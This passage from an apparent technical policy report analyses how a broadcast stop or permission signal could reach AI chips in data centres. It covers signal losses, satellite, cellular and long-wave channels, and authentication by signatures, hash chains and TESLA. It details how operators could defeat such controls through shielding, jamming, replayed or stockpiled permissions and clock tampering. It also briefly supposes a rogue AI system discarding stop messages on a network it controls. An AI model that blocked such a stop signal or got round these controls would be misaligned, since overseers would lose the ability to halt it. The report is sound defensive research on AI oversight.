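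The signal loss through the server case is the least certain item in the budget below. Chen et al. describe the equipment in their cabinet as having its own well-shielded enclosures, and nobody appears to have published a loss figure for an AI server at GPS frequencies. For comparison, *Satellite Navigation for the Age of Autonomy* (2020), a proposal for a new navigation system, allows for a 25 dB loss through the wall of a shipping container. A server case's ventilation holes let little of the signal through because they are much smaller than the 19-centimetre GPS wavelength. The budget assumes a loss of 20 dB for the case and 7.5 dB for the cabinet.

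According to ManualsOnline's *GPS 15 Technical Specifications*, an old Garmin GPS module needs a signal of at least −135 dBm, which leaves only 6.5 dB to spare outdoors. Modern receivers can use weaker signals. *A LoRaWAN Wireless Sensor Network for Data Center Temperature Monitoring* (Polonelli, Brunelli and colleagues, 2019) gives a more generous limit of −148 dBm for a cheap radio module designed for long range and low data rates. Some GPS receivers can follow an even weaker signal once they have locked on to it, but reading data from it requires a stronger signal.

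With a satellite 45 degrees up, the signal reaching a chip in a traditional building is −128.5 − 23 − 7.5 − 20 = −179 dBm. That is 31 dB too weak, so the satellite would have to transmit about 1,300 times as much power. In a thermally efficient building, the signal is −194 dBm and the shortfall is 46 dB, a factor of 40,000. No plausible correction to the assumed 20 dB would make up either shortfall.

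Satellite GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that chips in data centres are unlikely to receive GPS consistently because of the bare metal and radio interference around them. When a buyer asked on a network engineers' mailing list whether a GPS clock would work inside a data centre, Job (2019) replied that it would not if the antenna was indoors.

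### What people have measured inside data centres

Radio can work well in a data centre if the transmitter is also inside. Polonelli and colleagues placed 20 battery-powered temperature sensors in CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre, some in the aisles between racks, others under the floor, and a few inside metal air-conditioning ducts. Every 30 seconds, each sensor sent a short message to a receiver 60 metres away in another part of the building. The network collected more than six million measurements over six months. In a sample month, about 0.55% of messages collided, and automatic retransmission recovered the lost data.

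However, these sensors were outside the server cases, and their signals were much stronger than satellite signals are when they reach the ground. If a sensor transmitted 10 milliwatts, its signal after 60 metres of clear air would be about −57 dBm, or 70 dB above the GPS minimum. The signal could therefore lose much of its strength passing the racks and still be usable. The trial shows that radio can work in a machine room despite racks, pipes and electrical noise, but it did not measure how much signal is lost through the outer walls or on the way into a server.

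Other studies have looked at radio links that might replace some of the cables in a data hall. *A Measurement-Calibrated AI-Assisted Digital Twin for Terahertz Wireless Data Centers* (2026) used measurements to build a computer model of a hall, in which a transmitter on the ceiling covered more than 95% of positions. One on top of a rack covered only about 70% because other racks stood in the way. These percentages would not apply at GPS frequencies, which are far lower, because lower-frequency waves bend more easily around obstacles. But a repeater that brings an outdoor signal into the hall would probably also work better from a high position.

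Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a satellite signal, or any other outside broadcast, taken inside a working AI server. Such a test would cost little compared with a switch and would settle the largest uncertainty in the link budget.

### A stronger signal from orbit

GPS signals are weak partly because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up and each one spreads its signal over more than a third of the Earth. Iridium, a satellite communications company, has 66 satellites at about 780 kilometres that carry a service called Satellite Time and Location (STL), which gives receivers a time and position without GPS. O'Gara and colleagues mention it as a possible way to check where AI chips are.

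In October 2025 Iridium announced an 8 by 8 millimetre receiver chip for this service, which it planned to start selling in mid-2026. The company says the signal is 1,000 times more powerful than GPS and can work inside buildings (Inside GNSS, *Iridium Unveils Revolutionary Global GPS Device Protection on a Chip*). The chip is small enough to fit on the circuit board beside a GPU, but it also needs an antenna a few centimetres long, placed where the signal can reach it.

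A factor of 1,000 is 30 dB. *Satellite Navigation for the Age of Autonomy* gives the same figure and estimates that 30 dB is enough for the signal to pass through two reinforced-concrete walls or one shipping-container wall and still be as strong as GPS outdoors. The low orbit accounts for only part of the gain. *LEO Satellite and RIS* (2023) puts the typical net improvement from low orbit at 10 dB, and notes that a building weakens the signal by the same amount whatever the satellite's altitude. Focusing the power into narrow beams can add more.

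Independent tests support the claim that the service works indoors. GPS World's *NIST confirms STL as reliable timing source even indoors* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2020 that the service provided reliable time deep inside a building where GPS did not reach. PR Newswire's *PNT Study by European Commission Showcases Performance of STL* describes trials by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the middle of a large building's ground floor, with a small antenna on top of a filing cabinet in one trial and inside it in another. A metal filing cabinet is a rough stand-in for a server case, though it contains no electronics to produce radio noise.

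Put into the budget, the extra 30 dB brings the signal at the chip to −149 dBm in a traditional building, just 1 dB short of the yardstick. In a thermally efficient one it is −164 dBm, which is 16 dB short. Because losses vary so much, a more useful result is the share of positions with enough signal. The ITU formula gives these shares for a satellite 45 degrees up, with the cabinet and case losses held fixed:

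| Where the antenna is | Building | GPS | Iridium timing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cabinet, outside the server case | Traditional | 12% | 97% |
| In the cabinet, outside the server case | Thermally efficient | 2% | 62% |
| Inside the server case | Traditional | 0% | 45% |
| Inside the server case | Thermally efficient | 0% | 12% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed losses, but moving the antenna outside the case makes a large difference. However, an operator can find and disconnect an external antenna more easily.

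Sending the message more slowly would help because, other things being equal, a receiver needs only a tenth of the power if each bit lasts ten times as long. Closing a 16 dB gap this way would mean transmitting at a fortieth of the speed. A 200-byte message, enough for the three signatures in Buterin's scheme, takes 32 seconds at the GPS rate of 50 bits per second. At a fortieth of that rate it would take about 21 minutes. A low-orbit satellite passes out of view in roughly ten minutes, so several satellites would have to transmit the message in turn. The delay would be acceptable for a weekly permission signal but slow for an emergency stop.

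The Iridium service transmits time and location data, so the company would have to add a new kind of message before it could carry either signal. *From Cell Towers to Satellites* (2025) concludes that direct links between satellites and phones are infeasible indoors under standard conditions, with concrete walls weakening the signal by 20 to 30 dB and coated glass by 25 to 40 dB. Much of the difficulty is in getting the phone's reply to the satellite, because the phone has a weak transmitter and a small antenna. A one-way message avoids that problem because the chip only has to receive it.

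### Masts on the ground

A transmitter a kilometre away can deliver a far stronger signal than one in orbit. For example, a mobile-phone mast might transmit 40 watts (46 dBm) at 800 megahertz (MHz) through an antenna that adds 15 dB by concentrating the signal. One kilometre of clear air weakens the signal by about 90 dB, and a reasonable allowance for trees and other buildings is another 35 dB. The signal outside the data centre would then be 46 + 15 − 90 − 35 = −64 dBm, about 64 dB above the GPS minimum.

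| | GPS | Iridium timing service | Mast 1 km away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the building | −128.5 dBm | −98.5 dBm | −64 dBm |
| Loss through a thermally efficient building | 38 dB | 38 dB | 31 dB |
| Loss through the cabinet and server case | 27.5 dB | 27.5 dB | 27.5 dB |
| At the chip | −194 dBm | −164 dBm | −122.5 dBm |
| Compared with a −148 dBm receiver | 46 dB short | 16 dB short | 25.5 dB to spare |

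An ordinary phone would still fail inside the server case, because fast mobile data needs a signal of roughly −100 dBm. A sensitive receiver would pick up a slow, narrowband signal there with a comfortable margin. At ten kilometres in a built-up area, though, the same mast's signal would be about 35 dB weaker, which is nearly 10 dB too weak for that receiver. Covering a country would therefore take a dense network of masts. Mobile operators already have such networks and can use them to send one message to every phone in an area at once.

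The loss through a building's walls and windows also depends on the signal's frequency. *Cellular Wireless Networks in the Upper Mid-Band* (2023) plots the loss through common materials at frequencies above those that most phones now use. Ordinary glass and wood weaken a signal by less than 8 dB throughout, and heat-reflecting glass by more than 20 dB, while concrete goes from fairly transparent to almost opaque as the frequency rises. A shutdown signal should therefore use the lower cellular bands. *Measurements of Building Attenuation in 450 MHz LTE Networks* (2024) covers one of these bands and found no earlier specialised work on indoor losses for mobile networks at 450 MHz, but it did not study data centres.

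If the authority already knows which building's chips it wants to stop, it could park a lorry with a transmitter outside instead of using a national network. The signal would be even stronger at 100 metres and would affect fewer other sites.

### Long waves

Metal absorbs much less of a radio signal at much lower frequencies. A radio wave entering a metal sheet loses 8.7 dB for every "skin depth" it travels, and the skin depth grows as the frequency falls. At 1 GHz the skin depth of copper is about two thousandths of a millimetre, so a sheet half a millimetre thick absorbs more than 2,000 dB, according to RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the shielding effectiveness of an enclosure*. Any signal inside the case at GPS frequencies has therefore come in through holes, seams or cables, not through the metal itself. At 60 kilohertz (kHz), a frequency that some radio clocks use, the skin depth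 is about 0.27 millimetres, and the same sheet absorbs only 16 dB.

RF Essentials also lists magnetic fields below 100 kHz as the hardest for thin shields to block. The IEEE conference paper *Cabinet shielding inherent in standard equipment racks* (2004) found that ordinary racks did not reliably provide significant shielding below a few hundred megahertz. But it relied on tests of the radio noise that equipment gives off, and the usual rules for those tests cover only frequencies well above long wave. Server cases are also commonly made of steel, which is magnetic and absorbs more than copper at low frequencies. The joints in the case would heavily affect how much long-wave signal reaches a chip, and nobody seems to have measured that amount.

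Noise may be a worse problem than shielding. Computer power supplies switch current on and off tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second, which produces interference in and around the long-wave band. A single cheap charger often stops a nearby radio clock from receiving its time signal, and a data hall has thousands of power supplies.

These wavelengths also require large transmitting antennas. At 60 kHz one wave is five kilometres long, so an efficient transmitter needs masts hundreds of metres tall, though a receiver can use a coil on a magnetic rod a few centimetres long. Navies reach submerged submarines with very low frequency (VLF) stations, which transmit below 30 kHz and have even larger antennas. The table gives rough figures for each channel.

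| Channel | Reach of one transmitter | Receiving antenna | Data rate | Time to send 200 bytes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS-type satellite | Over a third of the Earth | A few centimetres | 50 bits per second | 32 seconds | Global, outdoors |
| Iridium timing service | A few thousand kilometres | A few centimetres | Not given in Iridium's announcement | Unknown | Global, many buildings |
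| Long-wave time signal | 1,000–2,000 km | Rod of a few centimetres | About 1 bit per second | 27 minutes | A continent, with a few stations |
| VLF | Several thousand kilometres | Rod or loop | Tens to hundreds of bits per second | Seconds to half a minute | Most of the world, with a few large stations |
| Cellular mast | A few kilometres | A few centimetres | Thousands of bits per second or more | A second or two | Wherever there is a mobile network |

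Cellular masts have the best chance of reaching a receiver in an ordinary server, and VLF might be worth testing. Both have political as well as technical drawbacks. The masts belong to companies under a single country's jurisdiction, so a foreign authority could not rely on them. A VLF station is a large, conspicuous target.

### An antenna on the roof

Data centres have long been able to receive GPS, which they use to keep their clocks accurate. Job advised renting a spot on the roof, having the facility's staff install the antenna there, and running a cable down to the clock in the rack. HUBER+SUHNER's *Revolutionising GNSS connectivity for hyperscale data centers*, a case study from a cable and antenna manufacturer, describes a system that uses optical fibre instead of copper cable and feeds 16 endpoints from each antenna. If each endpoint served one server with eight AI chips, a site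 with 10,000 chips would need 79 antennas. The system can be expanded, and a distribution network inside the building could reduce the number of antennas.

A repeater in the hall would remove the need for cables to each server. It would take the signal from the roof and retransmit it from the ceiling, where the terahertz study found the best coverage. Since every chip receives the same message, one repeater would also avoid the interference that *Tri-Band Channel Measurement-Enabled Multi-Layer Digital Twin for Terahertz Wireless Data Centers* (2026) calculated for halls where many racks transmit to one another at once.

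Either arrangement removes almost all the losses in the budget, but it gives control back to the operator. The operator's staff decide where the antenna goes and maintain it. They can unplug the cable or insert a device that holds back some messages. An outside body could own the antenna and seal the connections, as an electricity company does with its meter, and inspectors could check the seals. That would make tampering more likely to be caught, but someone inside the building could still cut the cable at the critical moment.

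Because each chip can check the signature itself, a single receiver on the roof could also decode the message and pass it on over the data centre's network. But a rogue AI system that controlled the network could discard the message, so the cable from the antenna to the chips would have to be separate from it.

### Sites that help, neglect or resist

At a cooperative site, the rooftop antenna works for either design, because the operator wants the message to arrive and will repair a broken receiver. Unlike a telephone call, a stop signal could then halt the chips even if nobody in the control room was awake.

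A negligent operator does nothing to block the signal but has not installed an antenna, or has let one break. A stop signal then has to get through the walls. Under the assumptions above, an Iridium-strength signal would reach 12% of antennas inside server cases in thermally efficient buildings, and the authority could not know which ones. A permission design would halt the chips at such a site within one period, so the operator would soon discover the broken antenna.

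An operator who resists can shield the chips. A continuous metal enclosure, or Faraday cage, keeps out radio waves and has many legitimate uses, such as testing electronics. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) describes a ready-made cabinet for standard servers, with a stated attenuation of up to 100 dB at 10 GHz. Attenuation of that order at 800 MHz would reduce the signal from the mast a kilometre away to about −164 dBm, before any losses from walls or server cases. Strengthening the broadcast is a poor solution, because offsetting 100 dB would take ten billion times the power.

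Shielding can defeat a stop signal but not a permission scheme, because a chip that needs permissions to run halts when they are blocked. Clive Robinson, a reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, made the same point in a comment on Schneier's post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). He argued that server racks already act as Faraday shields, as do the buildings that house them. He added that the owner would easily notice a scheme based on "stay alive" messages, but this is no disadvantage for a publicly agreed switch.

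Another commenter suggested that a chip could treat a persistent lack of signal as evidence of shielding and quietly fail a few years later. This would turn a stop-signal design into a permission design, in which the chip needs a new permission every few years to keep working. It would also affect owners with innocent reasons for shielding, such as governments and militaries that keep some computers in shielded rooms to prevent eavesdropping. Those chips would need to get their permissions by cable or memory stick.

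Jamming, or drowning out the signal with a stronger one, has the same effect on the chip as shielding. *Satellite Navigation for the Age of Autonomy* estimates that a half-watt jammer, of the kind some drivers use to hide from vehicle trackers, disrupts GPS within about 750 metres. Against a signal 30 dB stronger than GPS, the radius falls to about 20 metres. The stronger signal would therefore protect well against a saboteur outside the fence who wants to block permission signals, but not against an operator who wants to block a stop signal and can work within a metre of the receiver.

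Interference can also be accidental. At Equinix's LD4 data centre, an engineer with a handheld detector traced poor GPS reception to a customer's antenna. Reception improved as soon as the antenna was out of service, according to Chronos Technology's *Chronos Detecting Rogue Antenna* (2025). Under a permission design, a fault like that could stop every chip on the site unless staff found it in time. Equinix's timing service allows for such losses by keeping a rubidium clock in each of its master clocks. According to Jantzen's *What happens when GNSS (GPS) receiver loses its connection?*, that clock drifts by no more than 1.5 milliseconds in 24 hours without a satellite signal. Publishing permissions a day ahead would also give staff 24 hours to find a fault.

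## How a chip that cannot reply could check that a broadcast is genuine

A chip that receives a broadcast must check that the authority sent it. Websites and banking apps verify who they are dealing with by exchanging messages, but a chip that only listens has to rely on the broadcast itself and on whatever the manufacturer built into the chip, perhaps ten years earlier. It must reject both forged messages and replays of old genuine ones. The attacker may be the chip's own operator, who can choose which messages reach it, delay them for months and cut its power at any time.

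A chip needs a way to check broadcast messages that does not also let it forge them. The check that takes the least computation uses a shared secret key, which does not meet this requirement. The authority uses the key to compute a short tag for the message, called a message authentication code (MAC), and the chip recomputes the tag and compares the two. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005) explain in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* that this fails in a broadcast because every receiver has the key, so any of them could impersonate the sender to all the others.

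A chip can use a public key to check a broadcast's digital signature. The signed message can include a number or date that lets the chip detect a replay, as in "permission number 212, valid until 14 March". Petrie wires the public key into the circuit because a key written in after manufacture could be wrong, by accident or on purpose, but nobody can change a wired key later.

### A hash chain in four steps

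A hash chain does a similar job with much less data. Lamport devised it in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (1981) for people logging in to a computer over a line that an intruder could tap. It relies on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The authority starts with a secret number, applies the function repeatedly, and publishes the results in reverse order.

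As a toy example, let the function be "square the number, divide by 10,403 and keep the remainder". Starting from 1,234, the chain is:

| Value | How the authority gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K<sub>4</sub> | Picks it at random | 1,234 |
| K<sub>3</sub> | Applies the function to 1,234 | 3,918 |
| K<sub>2</sub> | Applies the function to 3,918 | 6,299 |
| K<sub>1</sub> | Applies the function to 6,299 | 359 |
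| K<sub>0</sub> | Applies the function to 359 | 4,045 |

The manufacturer stores 4,045 in every chip, and the authority keeps the other values secret. The chain then supplies four weekly permissions:

1. In week one the authority broadcasts 359. The chip applies the function, gets 4,045, and runs for a week. It now stores 359 instead.
2. In week two it receives 6,299, which gives 359, so it runs for another week and stores 6,299.
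3. In week three the authority broadcasts 3,918, but the chip misses it and halts.
4. In week four it receives 1,234. One application gives 3,918, which does not match, but a second gives 6,299, which does. The chip restarts.

Someone who has heard 359 and 6,299 would have to reverse the function to produce the next permission. With numbers this small, they could quickly do that by trial and error, so real chains use a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and values of about 128 bits. A chain of 520 values would cover ten years of weekly permissions.

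The same chain could carry stop signals if odd-numbered values meant "halt" and even-numbered ones meant "resume". Replaying a recording of K<sub>1</sub> would have no effect on a chip that had already accepted K<sub>2</sub>. But a chip that was switched off during both broadcasts would still hold K<sub>0</sub>, and the recording would halt it until it received K<sub>2</sub>. The authority would therefore have to keep repeating the latest value. A hash chain also cannot carry an instruction that the designers did not plan for, such as "halt only batch 17", whereas a signature can cover any text.

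### Delayed keys and the Galileo satellites

The TESLA protocol, which Perrig and colleagues describe, combines a hash chain with MACs so that one sender can authenticate a long stream of messages cheaply:

1. The sender prepares a hash chain and assigns each key in it to a time slot. Receivers start with a signed copy of K<sub>0</sub>.
2. In each slot, the sender broadcasts its message with a MAC computed from that slot's key, which is still secret.
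3. The receiver checks its clock to make sure the sender cannot have released the key yet, and stores the message.
4. The sender releases the key one or more slots later.
5. The receiver applies the one-way function to the key until it reaches a value it already trusts. It then recomputes the MAC and accepts the message if the two match.

Once the sender releases a key, anyone can make valid MACs with it, so the receiver depends on its clock to reject forgeries. If the clock is slow, the receiver may accept a forgery made with a key that has already been released.

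Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, uses TESLA in its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) service. OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, every truck and bus newly registered in the EU has needed an OSNMA-compatible tachograph, a device that records driving times. One manufacturer has built the check into the hardware of a chip for wearables and asset trackers, so a circuit for it would probably fit on a GPU too.

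The service uses 40 bits of the signal every two seconds (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*). A satellite sends navigation data in one 30-second block, the tags for that data in the next block and the key in the one after, so a receiver can confirm the data about a minute after it arrives. The receiver also needs the signed K<sub>0</sub>. Under the signal's specification, the European Union's *Galileo OSNMA SIS ICD* (2022), a satellite sends this in 104-bit pieces, one every 30 seconds. With 128-bit keys and a 512-bit signature there are eight pieces, which take four minutes to arrive from a single satellite. Different satellites send different pieces at the same time, so a receiver that picks up several satellites will finish sooner.

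The tags can be short. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) explains that a forger gets only one try at each scheduled message, so with a 32-bit tag the chance of a successful forgery is one in 4.3 billion. An operator attacking its own chips would have more tries. With 10,000 chips and one guess per chip every 30 seconds, it could expect one success in about 149 days, which would unlock one chip for one period. With 40-bit tags, the wait would be about 100 years.

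OSNMA authenticates the data that the satellites send, such as their orbits, clock corrections and status flags. It does not stop jamming or authenticate the signal's arrival time, which a receiver uses to work out its distance from each satellite. An attacker who delays genuine signals can therefore still produce a false position. Galileo is testing a separate Signal Authentication Service to close this gap, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal tests began on 3 December 2025. The gap would matter to a chip that also set its clock by the satellites, but not to one that only had to read a message.

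*Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which replayed and forged messages passed the check when the attacker could alter the receiver's clock. A truck driver has limited means of doing that, but a data-centre operator can remove the chip and tamper with it using workshop equipment.

For a shutdown switch, this weakness probably outweighs the computation TESLA saves. Perrig and colleagues put the computation needed for MACs at between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of that needed for signatures, which helps a receiver that handles a constant stream of messages, but a chip that checks one message a minute can handle signatures. Signatures also provide better evidence, since a court could tell from a signed stop order who had issued it. A recorded TESLA message proves nothing to a third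 party, because anyone could have produced it after its key was released.

### Clocks, counters and late messages

Whichever method the authority chooses, the chip also has to check that a genuine message is current. A saboteur could replay an old stop signal after the chips had resumed work. If the chips instead need regular permission to keep running, the operator is more likely to be the one cheating. It could record this week's permission signal, keep it from the chip, and deliver it after the authority had stopped issuing new ones.

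A signed date is not enough for a chip to detect that a message has been delayed. It shows that the authority signed the message on or after some date, but someone may have recorded the message and replayed it months later. A chip can safely move its stored date forward when it receives a newer message, but to detect a delay it needs its own clock that the operator cannot alter.

A stored counter, like the record of licence numbers in Petrie's firmware scheme, is simpler: the chip rejects any number it has already passed.

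| | Trusted clock | Stored counter |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip needs | An oscillator and a battery, both protected against tampering | Memory that survives a power loss and that nobody can wind back |
| Cost | No published figure for an AI chip | About 2,000 write-once bits for five years of daily permissions, by Petrie's estimate |
| After a power loss | Keeps time until the battery runs out | Keeps its number |
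| A used message comes again | The chip rejects it once it is out of date | The chip rejects it |
| An unused message comes late | The chip rejects it | The chip accepts it |

A counter is enough for stop signals, provided the "resume" message has a higher number than the stop it cancels. The authority would rarely send stop signals, so a few dozen bits might last the chip's whole life.

Permissions are harder because of the last row. A chip might sit in a warehouse for 26 weeks while its owner records every weekly permission. If each permission allows a week of running from the moment the chip receives it, the owner can feed them in one at a time and run the chip for half a year after the authority stops issuing new ones. A chip with a counter but no clock can store up as much running time as it has spent idle, so owners who kept spare chips would have the largest reserves.

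A clock prevents stockpiling of permissions by enforcing an expiry date, but an operator might tamper with it. If an operator could make the clock's oscillator run at half speed, a week's permission would last two weeks. Counting the chip's working cycles instead avoids this problem, since slowing the cycles also slows the work, but it makes stockpiling possible again. The safest arrangement is probably a numbered permission with an expiry date, checked against both a counter and a clock.

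Weekly permissions do not require a very accurate clock. An ordinary quartz oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or less than two hours in ten years. TESLA requires a more accurate clock. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require the clock to be within 15 seconds of Galileo's time. An uncorrected quartz oscillator would exceed that limit in about nine days. For less accurate clocks, Galileo also sends slow tags, whose keys come five minutes later. These allow an error of 165 seconds, or about three months of drift. A receiver with a larger clock error must not use the service.

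A power loss is therefore most serious for a chip that relies on a clock. The guidelines suggest using a battery-powered clock, or getting the time from an external clock or a secure network connection. But the operator controls any external clock in the building, and a network connection requires the chip to send messages. The guidelines also warn that the time a receiver computes from authenticated Galileo data is not itself authenticated, so resetting the clock from it is risky. If the battery failed, a chip could fall back on Petrie's nonces, and staff would carry its request out of the building and bring the licence back.

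A counter survives the power loss, but the chip may have to wait afterwards. If the allowance returns to zero at power-on, as in Petrie's design, a chip that has already used this week's number must stay off until the next one, possibly for days. Giving each hour a new number would shorten the wait to an hour, but ten years contain 87,600 hours, too many for write-once memory that uses one bit per message. Rewritable memory could store the count in 17 bits, but an attacker can change it more easily. Petrie also points out that write-once bits need a high-voltage supply, which an attacker might disable. The chip should therefore confirm that a bit has changed before it accepts the permission.

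### How long a signature takes to send

The signature that authenticates an order can take longer to send than the order itself. At the GPS rate of 50 bits per second, a 512-bit elliptic-curve signature takes about 10 seconds. Galileo's open service runs at 125 bits per second, according to Inside GNSS's *Design Drivers and New Trends for Navigation Message Authentication Schemes for GNSS*, so the same signature would take about four seconds.

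A chip that has to last ten years may need a longer signature, because a large enough quantum computer could work out the secret key behind an elliptic-curve signature from the public key. Nobody has built such a machine, but NIST, the US standards institute, has already selected signature methods meant to resist one. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the main method, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits), which take about 6.5 minutes to send. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025) gives a signature size of 666 bytes for Falcon-512, and *A Lightweight Post-Quantum Authentication Framework for 5G Base Station Bootstrapping* (2026) uses a signature of only 186 bytes.

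| Proof attached to the message | Size | Time at 50 bits per second | Time for three signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash-chain value | 16 bytes | 2.6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 10 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Compact quantum-resistant signature | 186 bytes | 30 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 1.8 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 6.5 minutes | 19 minutes |

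The 186-byte signature needs a public key of 4,912 bytes. A single receiver can easily store this key, but storing it in each of Petrie's thousands of blocks would roughly double the size of each block.

Long signatures are also more likely to fail, because one wrong bit makes the whole signature invalid. If one bit in 10,000 arrives wrong, 95% of elliptic-curve signatures arrive intact but only 14% of ML-DSA-44 signatures. The authority would have to add error correction, or send the signature in pieces that the chip could collect over several repeats, as Galileo does.

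Signature size hardly matters on a mobile-phone mast. On a long-wave transmitter sending one bit per second, an ML-DSA-44 signature would take over five hours, which is tolerable for a permission published a day ahead but too slow for an emergency stop. The authority could instead send the long signature in advance. Each signed weekly message could include the result of applying a one-way hash function to a secret stop code. To halt the chips, the authority would broadcast the 16-byte code, and the chips would apply the same function and compare the result with the one they already held. Hash functions stand up well to known quantum attacks, so the short code would not be the weakest part of the scheme.

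### Requiring several signatures

If one secret key controls every chip, a single thief or corrupt official could misuse it. Buterin's scheme avoids this by requiring three international bodies to all sign. The simplest way to build it is to store three public keys in each chip, which then checks three signatures. With hash chains instead of signatures, each body would have its own chain, and the chip would need the next value from all three.

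Buterin's rule requires all the bodies to sign a permission for the chips to keep running, so any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If a stop signal also needed every signature, any one body could prevent a stop. If it needed two signatures out of three, a thief with one key could not issue a stop, and two bodies could still issue one if the third lost its key.

A threshold signature does the same with less data. Each body holds a share of a single secret key, and enough of them can together compute one ordinary signature without ever assembling the key in one place. Three signers then need 10 seconds of GPS airtime instead of 31, and the chip's circuit is the same as for a single signer. The bodies can also issue new shares when membership changes, without altering any chips. But the chip cannot identify which bodies signed, so outsiders would have to trust the bodies' own records.

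### Replacing a key by broadcast

Even well-guarded keys may leak within ten years. OSNMA can replace its signing key over the air, using a Merkle tree. Its operators prepare up to 16 public keys in advance and compute a hash of each. They combine and hash the 16 results in pairs to get eight, then four, then two, and finally one 256-bit value, called the root. The receiver stores only the root. To introduce a new key, the satellites broadcast it with the four intermediate hashes that link it to the root. The receiver calculates a root from the key and these hashes, and accepts the key if the result matches the stored root.

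The whole message is about 1,300 bits long and would take 26 seconds to send at the GPS rate. Someone who stole the current signing key could not add a key to the tree, so the authority could always move on to the next key. Aircraft navigation receivers have much the same problem as a silent chip, because they have no outside network to fetch keys from. In a Stanford University thesis, Neish developed a method for delivering keys to these receivers over the air.

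When Galileo cancels a compromised key, it tells receivers not to use the authentication data for at least two hours while it sends out the replacement. A navigation receiver can keep working without authentication during that time. A chip that needs a new permission every hour would halt, but one with several days left on its permission would keep running. For more serious failures, Galileo has an alert message that tells receivers to discard all their keys and connect to a server, but a chip with no outgoing connection cannot reach the server.

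The root can also change, though the EU expects to replace it only rarely, typically after more than ten years. Yet the EU issued a new Merkle tree while preparing for the operational phase, as the European GNSS Service Centre's *Updated documentation and cryptographic material* records. Receivers could get the new root from a server, but chips with the old root wired in could not have switched to it.

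An unwilling operator with a stolen permission key could stop its chips from receiving the authority's cancellation of that key and go on forging permissions, a problem Galileo does not face. The chips therefore need a limit on each key that applies without any message. One way is to make each key valid only for a fixed range of message numbers, say 52 weekly permissions. A thief could then use a key for at most a year, and the 16 keys in a Galileo-sized tree would last 16 years.

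### When the algorithm itself weakens

Replacing a key does not help if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind every key of that type. HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature method, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours of work with one researcher, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method on 29 July.

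No product used HAWK, the larger versions remain impractical to break, and the attack does not apply to ML-DSA or Falcon. But chip makers who had wired HAWK into their hardware in 2025 would have had no good remedy. Keeping the intended level of security would mean doubling the key size, and a finished circuit cannot be changed to handle larger keys. Anthropic cites a worse failure, that of SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of the US standards process, which turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

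Putting the algorithm in firmware would make it replaceable, but would also give attackers a way to replace it. Petrie instead suggests building several algorithms into each chip, with different blocks using different ones. Some of his options do not suit a broadcast, because blocks that share a secret key with the authority, or hold a list of secret bits that licences gradually reveal, need a separate reply to each chip's nonce. Different public-key algorithms would work, provided the chip required a valid signature from every one of them. If it accepted any one, a forger would only have to break the weakest. Sending both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA-44 signature would take 6.6 minutes at the GPS rate, only ten seconds more than sending the ML-DSA-44 signature alone.

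## Broadcasts that already inform, switch or disable receivers

Authentication lets a chip recognise a genuine order, but the operator can still disconnect the receiver. Broadcasters have sent signals to equipment owned by other people for decades, and whether the owners cooperated has depended mostly on what they got in return. The table lists the main systems, starting with those whose signals have the least control over the receiver.

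| System | What the receiver does | Number of receivers | Does the owner want the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS | Works out the time and its own position | Billions | Yes |
| Military GPS keys | Renews its access to an encrypted signal | Hundreds of thousands | Yes |
| Galileo emergency warnings | Displays an alert | None yet, as the service is under development | Usually |
| Galileo beacon commands | Switches a distress beacon on or off | A few, in tests | The airline does, but the crew may not |
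| Radio Teleswitch | Switches an electricity meter or heating circuit | About 1.6 million in 2016 | Yes, because it brings cheaper electricity |
| Rocket destruct command | Destroys the rocket | Usually two per rocket | No, but it is a condition of launching |
| DirecTV, January 2001 | Disables a pirated smart card | Perhaps 100,000 cards | No, but it came with the television channels |

### GPS and the power to degrade it

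GPS satellites keep no list of receivers and give them no orders. A phone's owner can turn the function off at any time.

The US government once deliberately made the GPS signal less accurate for civilian users, under a policy called Selective Availability. It did this mainly by adding errors to the satellites' timing, which military receivers had keys to remove. US President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, the change took effect on all satellites at once, a few minutes after midnight in Washington.

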